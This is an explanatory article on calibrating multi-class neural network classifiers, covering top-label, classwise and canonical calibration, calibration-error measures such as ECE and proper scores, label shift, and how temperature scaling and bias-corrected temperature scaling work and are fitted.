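# Bias-corrected temperature scaling: calibrating multi-class neural networks and adapting them under distribution shift

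## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated?

Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained classifier outputs. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural network classifiers output a probability for every class. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the classes occur. For example, among all patients with a predicted 70% chance of influenza, about 70% should have influenza. Many neural networks are not calibrated. Temperature scaling (TS) corrects their probabilities with one fitted number, and BCTS adds one more number per class. Both are forms of post-hoc calibration, which leaves the trained network unchanged.

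*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low, which no single forecast could have shown. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proposed bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) for classifiers that must cope with a change in how common each class is.

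### From scores to probabilities

Take a network that sorts a clinic's patients into three classes: cold, influenza and pneumonia. For each patient, the network computes three scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

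Suppose a patient's logits are 2 for cold, 1 for influenza and 0 for pneumonia. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is cold, with a confidence of 0.67.

Training usually adjusts the network to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss. This is the average, over labelled examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The patient above adds 0.41 to the sum if the illness is a cold, 1.41 if it is influenza and 2.41 if it is pneumonia. Silva Filho and colleagues show why the split among the other classes matters even though each example's loss depends only on the probability of its true class. If the true chances in some group of cases are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the average loss for a prediction $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$ is $-(0.8 \ln s_1 + 0.2 \ln s_2)$, and only the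 prediction (0.8, 0.2, 0) minimizes it. The true probabilities therefore give the lowest NLL with unlimited data, but with a finite training set, a network can lower its training NLL while moving away from them.

For this reason, post-hoc calibration fits the correction on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Such sets are typically small, so researchers choose the correction from a restricted family of functions, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc methods with nearly 2,000 experiments.

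### Top-label, classwise and canonical calibration

With two classes, calibration has one meaning. With three or more it has several, and a classifier can satisfy one and fail another.

Top-label calibration concerns only the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted this definition: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for its confidence,

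$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Many authors call this "confidence calibration". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reserves the name "top-label" for a stricter condition, where accuracy must match confidence for each predicted class separately.

Classwise calibration looks at every class in turn. Among all inputs with predicted probability $s$ for class $k$, a share $s$ must belong to class $k$:

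$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = s) = s \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } s.$$

A network can satisfy top-label calibration without satisfying classwise calibration. Suppose the clinic's network predicts cold, influenza and pneumonia with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for half of the patients and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for the other half. In the first half, 70% have a cold, 20% influenza and 10% pneumonia. In the second half, the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. Every prediction has confidence 0.6, and the accuracy is 70% in the first half and 50% in the second, which averages to 60%, so top-label calibration holds exactly. Classwise calibration fails because 70% of the patients with a predicted probability of 0.6 for a cold have one.

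The same network has a systematic bias. Its average probability for a cold is 0.45, although 55% of the patients have one, and its average probability for influenza is too high. Classwise calibration would rule this out, since probabilities that are right at every level are also right on average. Real networks have this bias too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Alexandari and colleagues found significantly more systematic bias after TS than after BCTS. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points to class-by-class measurements on which TS did worse than vector scaling, even though TS had better top-label calibration. Vector scaling corrects each class with a separate multiplier and additive term.

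Canonical calibration is the strongest of the usual notions. It requires that, among inputs with the same vector of predicted probabilities, each class occurs at exactly the frequency predicted.

$$P(Y = k \mid p(X) = (s_1, \dots, s_K)) = s_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, constructed a classifier that is calibrated in both of the weaker senses and still fails this one. It outputs six vectors equally often. With the clinic's illnesses as the three classes, each row below stands for one vector, and each cell gives the predicted probability of an illness followed by its true frequency:

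| Cold | Influenza | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, true 50% | 30%, true 40% | 10%, true 10% |
| 60%, true 70% | 10%, true 0% | 30%, true 30% |
| 30%, true 40% | 60%, true 50% | 10%, true 10% |
| 10%, true 0% | 60%, true 70% | 30%, true 30% |
| 30%, true 20% | 10%, true 20% | 60%, true 60% |
| 10%, true 20% | 30%, true 20% | 60%, true 60% |

The confidence is always 60%, and the six accuracies average 60%. Each class is also calibrated on its own. For example, the two rows with a predicted 10% for cold have true frequencies of 0% and 20%, which average 10%. But no row's predicted probabilities all match the true frequencies. In the second row, the network gives influenza a probability of 10%, but none of the patients have it.

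Textbook accounts often rank the notions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) puts confidence calibration below classwise, and classwise below the joint calibration of all classes. Canonical calibration does imply the other two, but the lower step of the ranking has exceptions. Silva Filho and colleagues describe 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Predicted probabilities | Cases in each class |
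|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |

Every class is calibrated on its own. Yet the 20 predictions with confidence 0.4 are right only 7 times, an accuracy of 0.35.

The strongest notion is the hardest to check because few inputs share the same vector of predicted probabilities. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to distinguish a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from canonically calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* describes verification as infeasible with even four or five classes. Most experiments therefore report a weaker notion, and a classifier can do well on it while still making errors like those above.

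Calibration in any of these senses also does not guarantee that a classifier is useful. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is canonically calibrated, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out, but its accuracy is no better than chance. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) included such a predictor among 21 classifiers for tabular data (data in rows and columns), and it had the best average rank on an index that measures only calibration.

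### How well calibrated are networks before correction?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Concern about their calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues, who found that this no longer held for the networks of 2017. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85%. A more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, and its confidence was on average well above its accuracy. The ECE was between 4% and 10% across most of their image and text datasets.

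Guo and colleagues linked this overconfidence to capacity, because ECE grew as they made the networks deeper or wider. It also grew with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal signals during training, and with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training NLL by making its probabilities more extreme. The extra confidence is not warranted on new data. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the NLL on test images worsened over a long stretch even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

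Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved causation, and *h-calibration* (2025), which surveys later work, still describes the link to overfitting as hypothesised or empirically observed. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from outside classification. It studied networks that reconstruct scenes from images and attach a confidence to every pixel. When the researchers trained the confidence output to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on held-out images, as Guo and colleagues' account predicts.

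Some recent neural networks, however, are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent models were underconfident and less well calibrated than the older ones. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. The recent models had extensive pretraining and stronger regularisation. This fits the earlier link between weak regularisation and overconfidence, but a comparison of six finished models cannot separate the effects of pretraining and regularisation. The ImageNet results did not carry over to four biomedical image datasets, where convolutional networks were better calibrated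 than transformers, whatever their generation. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) still found overconfidence across families and sizes of models that answer questions about medical images.

Tabular models need correction less than image models do. Berta and colleagues compared uncorrected models with post-hoc correction methods by Brier score, a squared-error measure of the predicted probabilities. The uncorrected model beat about half of the methods, or somewhat fewer, on two-class tabular tasks, but fewer than a fifth on image tasks. For two-class problems, the best correction lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.035 for image models and only 0.0025 for recent tabular models. The image average comes from 13 experiments on three datasets, so its exact size is uncertain.

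Manokhin and Grønhaug found similar results on two-class tabular tasks. Before correction, the models with the lowest log loss were TabICL and TabPFN, two networks pretrained for tabular data, and CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which build on decision trees. Apart from TabPFN, these models seldom gained from correction. This may be partly because setting aside a calibration set left less data for training. A correction for general use must therefore be able to raise confidence as well as lower it, and some models are best left uncorrected.

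### Label shift and covariate shift

These measurements all assume that the classifier is used on data from the same distribution as the calibration data. The source is the distribution on which the model was trained and calibrated, and the target is the distribution on which it is used. $P$ denotes probabilities in the source and $Q$ denotes probabilities in the target, while $x$ is the input and $y$ is the class.

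Alexandari and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a disease outbreak. Suppose that before the outbreak, 60% of a clinic's patients have a cold, 20% have influenza and 20% have pneumonia. During the outbreak, the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%. Each illness still produces the same symptoms. This is label shift, also known as prior shift or prevalence shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

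$$Q(y) \neq P(y), \qquad Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$$

A patient with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to have influenza, so probabilities that were right in the source are wrong in the target. The assumption is plausible here because a disease can spread without changing the symptoms it causes. It would fail if a new strain caused different symptoms, or if news of the outbreak led people with much milder cases to seek care.

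Covariate shift holds the opposite relation fixed. The mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given the input does not:

$$Q(x) \neq P(x), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

The clinic would face covariate shift if it began to serve a retirement home. Older patients would become more common, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms would have the same chance of pneumonia as before. The overall share of pneumonia might well rise, so a change in class frequencies does not by itself show which kind of shift has occurred. Alexandari and colleagues note that the classifier cannot be adapted from unlabelled target data without some assumption of this sort.

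### Why a label is not enough

A predicted label is enough only when all mistakes are equally bad and the class frequencies never change. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rule for two-class problems in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. If that ratio changes, calibrated probabilities require only a new threshold from the same formula, whereas poorly calibrated ones require a new search for the best threshold on labelled data.

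Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that refers a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the clinic accepts automatic diagnoses only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, top-label calibration ensures that at most about 10% of them are wrong. An overconfident network would let more errors through, and an underconfident one would send doctors cases they didn't need to see.

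Sometimes the probabilities of the less likely classes matter too. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives a 0.9 probability that the road ahead is empty. The classifier may assign the remaining 0.1 to a person or to an animal. The predicted label and the confidence are the same in both cases, but the car may need to drive differently.

Adapting to new class frequencies requires the whole vector of probabilities. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by multiplying each class's probability by its importance weight, which is its target frequency divided by its source frequency, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the outbreak, the weights are 0.5 for cold, 3 for influenza and 0.5 for pneumonia. The patient with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 now has 0.30, 0.66 and 0.04, so the predicted class changes from cold to influenza.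 This change could not be predicted from the label "cold" alone, since a patient with a 0.99 probability of a cold has the same label and would keep it. The calculation assumes the new frequencies are known, but a real clinic would have to estimate them from undiagnosed patients.

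## How is calibration error measured?

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort labelled test examples by confidence into groups called bins, usually 10 to 20 of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

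where acc(b) is the accuracy in the bin and conf(b) is the average confidence. This is the top-label ECE, since it uses only the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, A and B, for 100 test inputs. It predicts A with confidence 0.8 for 50 inputs, of which 35 (70%) are A, and B with confidence 0.8 for the other 50, of which 45 (90%) are B. All 100 predictions fall into one bin. Their average confidence is 0.8 and their accuracy is (35 + 45)/100 = 0.8, so the ECE is |0.8 − 0.8| = 0.

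Yet the classifier is systematically biased towards A. Its probability for A is 0.8 on half of the 100 inputs and 0.2 on the other half, an average of 0.5, but only 35 + 5 = 40 inputs are A. The ECE is zero because overconfidence in A cancels underconfidence in B. Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat the different notions of calibration as equivalent when there are only two classes. They are equivalent if the probability always refers to the same class, such as A. Top-label calibration is a weaker condition even with two classes, because it pools predictions of A with predictions of B.

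### The effect of bins and sample size

Errors can also cancel within a bin because it groups predictions with different confidences. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues give an example with 1,000 predictions in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). 450 predictions have confidence 0.52 and are all wrong, and the other 550 have confidence 0.58 and are all right. With ten bins, they all fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.55 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

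*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. In one experiment, the researchers tested an image network on ImageNet after correcting its confidence. The calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. These figures use a root-mean-square version of the error, and the pattern was the same for the ECE.

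With limited data, chance pushes the ECE up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidences very close to 0.8. About 80 should be right, but the actual number will typically differ from 80 by about three, which gives an ECE of about 0.03 with a single bin. If the predictions are instead split evenly across ten narrow bins, the typical gap in each bin is about 0.10. The ECE averages the absolute gaps, so positive and negative gaps do not cancel, and the ECE is also about 0.10.

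Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this effect by simulating predictions with known calibration error, matched to the outputs of ten image networks. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for comparing correction methods because a good correction leaves little error. In a separate simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

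The size of the bias also differs between models. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two perfectly calibrated classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes, using one test example and one bin. One is always right and fully confident, so its estimated error is 0. The other always gives both classes a probability of 0.5, and its estimated error is 0.5. A model with a lower ECE is therefore not necessarily better calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend a significance test instead, in which one repeatedly draws new labels at random from the model's probabilities, recomputes the ECE, and checks how often it is at least as large as the observed value. If this rarely happens, the model is probably miscalibrated.

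Even the exact ECE, computed with unlimited data and no bins, can jump when the predictions change slightly. Suppose half of the inputs always belong to class A and the other half always belong to class B. A classifier that gives A a probability of 0.5 on every input has no calibration error. If it instead gives A a probability of 0.501 on the A inputs and 0.499 on the B inputs, the true frequencies of A at these two values are 1 and 0, and the error jumps to 0.499. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) characterise all such jumps and ask how much they affect existing results.

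### Measuring every class

To capture errors such as the one in the A/B example, Nixon and colleagues define a classwise measure, the static calibration error (SCE). It bins the probabilities of each of the $K$ classes separately and averages over the classes:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_b \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of inputs whose probability for class $k$ falls into bin $b$, conf(b,k) is the average of those probabilities, and acc(b,k) is the share of those inputs that belong to class $k$. In the A/B example, inputs with a predicted probability of 0.8 for A belong to A 70% of the time, and those with a predicted probability of 0.2 belong to A 10% of the time. The gaps are 0.1 in both bins for both classes, so the SCE is 0.1.

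How well a correction method appears to work can depend on the measure. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on the calibration set. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they computed the ECE for each class separately, the error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. They also ranked eight correction methods on CIFAR-10 by 32 versions of calibration error, and six of the eight came first on at least one.

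Classwise measures can make a poorly calibrated network look good when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of the probabilities for an input are close to zero, and nearly all of those classes are wrong. The gaps between these probabilities and the observed class frequencies are therefore tiny, and they dominate the average. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

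Equal-width bins also fill unevenly, because most predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Nixon and colleagues therefore tested adaptive binning, which gives every bin the same number of predictions. It made their rankings of correction methods less sensitive to the number of bins. In a classwise measure, however, it places most bins among the tiny probabilities, which makes a threshold more necessary. Roelofs and colleagues found that adaptive binning also reduces the bias of the top-label ECE, because equal-width bins put most of a confident network's predictions in the top bin.

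Values reported under the same metric name in different publications may not be comparable. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation of SCE computes a different quantity from the published definition. SCE can also mean "smooth calibration error", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different measures called "smooth ECE".

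Systematic bias is easier to measure because it is the difference between two averages and needs no bins. In the A/B example, the bias for A is 0.1, and its standard error would be about 0.012 with 1,000 test examples. But a classifier with no systematic bias can still be miscalibrated, for example if its predicted probabilities are too high in some ranges and too low in others.

### Debiased, kernel and smooth estimates

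The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, corrects for chance by subtracting the squared gap that chance alone would be expected to produce in each bin:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(b)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin holds ten predictions with confidence 0.8, and seven are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01. Subtracting the correction, 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, gives a negative result, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than linearly. The estimator still misses errors that cancel out within a bin.

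Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method, ECE-sweep, increases the number of equal-size bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic simulated models, but more on perfectly calibrated ones. They also used different error estimates to choose among three correction methods for each of the ten networks. ECE-sweep led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven networks, compared with three for the usual ECE.

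Smooth versions replace bins with weighted averages. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, average the differences between outcomes and predictions over nearby predictions, with more weight on closer ones. The width of this neighbourhood depends on the calibration error itself, so the user doesn't have to set it. If the SmoothECE is 0.05, some random adjustment of the predictions would make them perfectly calibrated while changing them by no more than 0.05 on average. Smoothing also removes the ECE's abrupt jumps. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, a change of 0.001 is enough to restore calibration. SmoothECE is defined for two-class problems, so with more classes it can assess only the confidence or one class at a time.

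The kernel calibration error uses the whole vector of predicted probabilities. It measures whether inputs with similar predicted vectors have errors in the same direction, which should not happen if the classifier is calibrated. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) derives unbiased estimators of this quantity and significance tests based on them. The measure depends on the kernel, the function that defines how similar two vectors are. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves for two-class problems that the Laplace kernel gives a measure that tracks the distance to the nearest calibrated predictions, but the Gaussian kernel does not. The kernel calibration error is harder to interpret than the ECE because it is not an average gap between probabilities and frequencies.

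### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the predicted probabilities and the class that occurs. It is proper if the true probabilities give the lowest average penalty. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is proper, and so is the Brier score,

$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. In the A/B example, the prediction (0.8, 0.2) has a penalty of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the input is A and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it is B.

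Proper scores need no bins and are easy to estimate from a test set, but they measure more than calibration. Let $c$ be the vector of true class frequencies among inputs with the same predicted vector $p$. The average Brier score is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2\Bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k (p_k - c_k)^2\Bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[1 - \sum_k c_k^2\Bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

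The refinement error is the uncertainty that would remain if the classifier replaced every predicted vector with the true frequencies. It is low when the classifier separates the inputs into groups that each consist almost entirely of one class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) explains that every proper score splits in this way, though each measures the two parts differently.

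In the A/B example, the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.3) where the prediction is (0.8, 0.2), and (0.1, 0.9) where it is (0.2, 0.8). The calibration error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in both halves of the data. The refinement error is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 in one half and 1 − 0.01 − 0.81 = 0.18 in the other, for an average of 0.30. The Brier score is the sum of the two errors, 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The NLL of 0.500 also splits into a calibration error of 0.032 and a refinement error of 0.468.

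The split also shows what is wrong with a classifier that always predicts the class frequencies, here (0.4, 0.6). Its calibration error is zero, or slightly above zero in practice because the frequencies come from a finite calibration set. The refinement error, however, rises to 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48, since the predictions no longer separate likely A inputs from likely B inputs. The table compares this constant prediction with the original classifier and with an ideal correction that outputs the true frequencies for each half:

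| Predictions | Top-label ECE | Calibration error (Brier) | Refinement error (Brier) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Ideal correction | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The top-label ECE is zero in all three cases. The Brier score ranks them sensibly, but it can't show which of two different networks is better calibrated, because a lower score may come from lower refinement error rather than better calibration.

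### Post-Hoc Improvement

This ambiguity disappears when researchers compare corrections of the same network. For this purpose, Berta and colleagues use a measure called Post-Hoc Improvement (PHI) in the CalArena benchmark. Let $f$ be the trained network, $g$ the correction and $\ell$ a proper score. PHI is the average score before correction minus the average score after it, on $n$ test examples:

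$$\Phi_\ell(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(g(f(x_i)), y_i\bigr)$$

A positive PHI means the correction helped. In the A/B example, the PHI in Brier score is 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02 for the ideal correction and 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 for the constant prediction.

The argument for PHI relies on the correction using only the network's output, not the original input. If the network gives two patients the same probabilities, their corrected probabilities will also match each other. A correction can merge groups of inputs that the network separated, but it cannot split a group, so it cannot lower the refinement error. If the average score falls, the calibration error must therefore have fallen by at least as much.

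A correction leaves the refinement error exactly unchanged if different network outputs remain different after it, so that no groups merge. This is true of both temperature scaling and bias-corrected temperature scaling, so any change they make to the expected score is a change in calibration error. Histogram binning merges groups, so it may lower the ECE while making the predictions less useful, which PHI penalizes.

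Berta and colleagues mainly use the Brier score because the NLL becomes infinite if a model gives the true class a probability of zero. They report the ECE only as a diagnostic, partly because binned estimates favour corrections that themselves use bins. PHI is an average, so it is subject to chance on a finite test set. It evaluates the whole probability vector, so a ranking by top-label calibration could differ from a ranking by PHI. It also does not measure how much calibration error remains after the correction.

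### Calibration error as the largest possible improvement

The best possible correction would replace every predicted vector with the true frequencies, which would remove all of the calibration error. The calibration error therefore equals the largest PHI any correction could achieve. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *V-ECE* to estimate the calibration error. They fit a flexible correction on four fifths of the test data, measure the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. The correction is temperature scaling followed by CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Because the fitted correction cannot outperform the best possible one, the estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error.

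With the Brier score, this procedure estimates a squared calibration error. V-ECE can also estimate the average absolute gap, summed over classes, by using a different loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \operatorname{sign}\bigl(g_k - f_k\bigr)\,\bigl(y_k - f_k\bigr)$$

Here $f_k$ and $g_k$ are the probabilities of class $k$ for input $i$ before and after correction. Only the direction of the correction matters. In the A/B example, the true frequencies for the prediction (0.8, 0.2) are (0.7, 0.3), so any correction that lowers A and raises B gives an expected value of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for these inputs, which is the total gap. The Brier score also depends on the size of the correction. A correction to (0.6, 0.4) would not improve it, since (0.6, 0.4) is as far from the true frequencies as the original prediction.

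To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of real classifiers for tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators. Its median estimate was 72% of the true absolute error but only 30% of the true squared error. On two-class problems, these figures were 84% and 37%. For the absolute error on these problems, an ordinary ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate as V-ECE. Simple binning is thus still reasonable for two classes, or for one confidence value per prediction.

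### What remains hard to estimate

Even with two classes, no method can measure the calibration error of every classifier. Temperature scaling outputs a continuous range of probabilities, so a test set may contain only one example with any given value. Estimating the true frequency at that value requires assuming that nearby values have similar frequencies, and the data cannot confirm this. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that for any choice of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. It proposes rounding the corrected probabilities to a limited set of values, which makes the error measurable but the predictions somewhat less precise.

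Classwise error is hard to estimate when there are many classes. The ImageNet experiment in that study used 25,000 images to measure calibration, or about 25 per class. Split across 15 bins, 25 images give very little information about the calibration error of a single class.

Canonical calibration error, which concerns the whole probability vector, is the hardest to estimate. If each probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, the number of possible vectors that sum to 1 is 66 for three classes and 92,378 for ten. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so most of the ten-class vectors would have no images. Better estimators can't remove the problem entirely, because *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* gives an exponential lower bound on the number of examples any method needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) still cites this kind of barrier.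 *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) tries to avoid it by defining a weaker error, which lies between a notion that needs exponentially many examples and one that doesn't.

Calibration error may be easier to estimate for real classifiers than in the worst case, and some estimators rely on this. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) uses kernels to estimate canonical calibration error. Under smoothness assumptions, its estimates of the true frequencies approach the correct values as the data grow, but they may still be inaccurate on a test set of ordinary size. In tests by Berta and colleagues with at most 26 classes, this estimator was too high 99% of the time. V-ECE was too high only 5% to 10% of the time, but it missed much of the error. A V-ECE clearly above zero is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a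 value near zero may only mean that the fitted correction failed to find the error.

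## How do temperature scaling and its bias-corrected form work?

Temperature scaling (TS) divides all of a network's logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) does the same and then adds a separate number, called a bias, to each class's logit. Both methods fit these numbers by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set.

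### The temperature

With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the corrected probability of class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The clinic patient from earlier has logits of 2 for cold, 1 for influenza and 0 for pneumonia. At $T = 2$ these become 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37, so the probability of a cold is 2.72/5.37, or 0.51. The table gives the results for four temperatures:

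| T | Cold | Influenza | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so it suits overconfident networks, while a temperature below 1 raises confidence. As $T$ grows, each of the three probabilities approaches 1/3, and as $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of a cold approaches 1.

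Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the network's accuracy stays the same. If $z_i > z_j$, then $z_i/T > z_j/T$ for any positive $T$, and the softmax preserves this order.

Temperature scaling can, however, change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one patient has probabilities (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) and another has (0.60, 0.39, 0.01). At $T = 2$ their confidences become 0.49 and 0.52, so the second patient now has the more confident diagnosis. A clinic that sends its least confident cases to a doctor might therefore send different patients after scaling. The ranking cannot change with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

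TS also works if only the probabilities $p_k$ are available, because dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling can use the logarithms of a model's probabilities in place of its logits. For any input, the two differ by a single constant, and adding a constant to every logit does not affect the softmax. But a probability of exactly zero stays zero at every temperature. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers gave one option a probability of 1.00, and no temperature could change those probabilities.

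### Fitting the temperature

The fitting is easier to analyse with $\beta = 1/T$, the inverse temperature. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ for calibration example $i$, and let $y_i$ be the true class. The NLL over $n$ examples is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

Differentiating the first term in the brackets gives $\sum_k q_{ik} z_{ik}$. This is the expected logit, the average of the example's logits weighted by its corrected probabilities. Differentiating the second term gives the logit of the true class. The slope of the NLL is zero when the two have the same average:

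$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k q_{ik} z_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i y_i}$$

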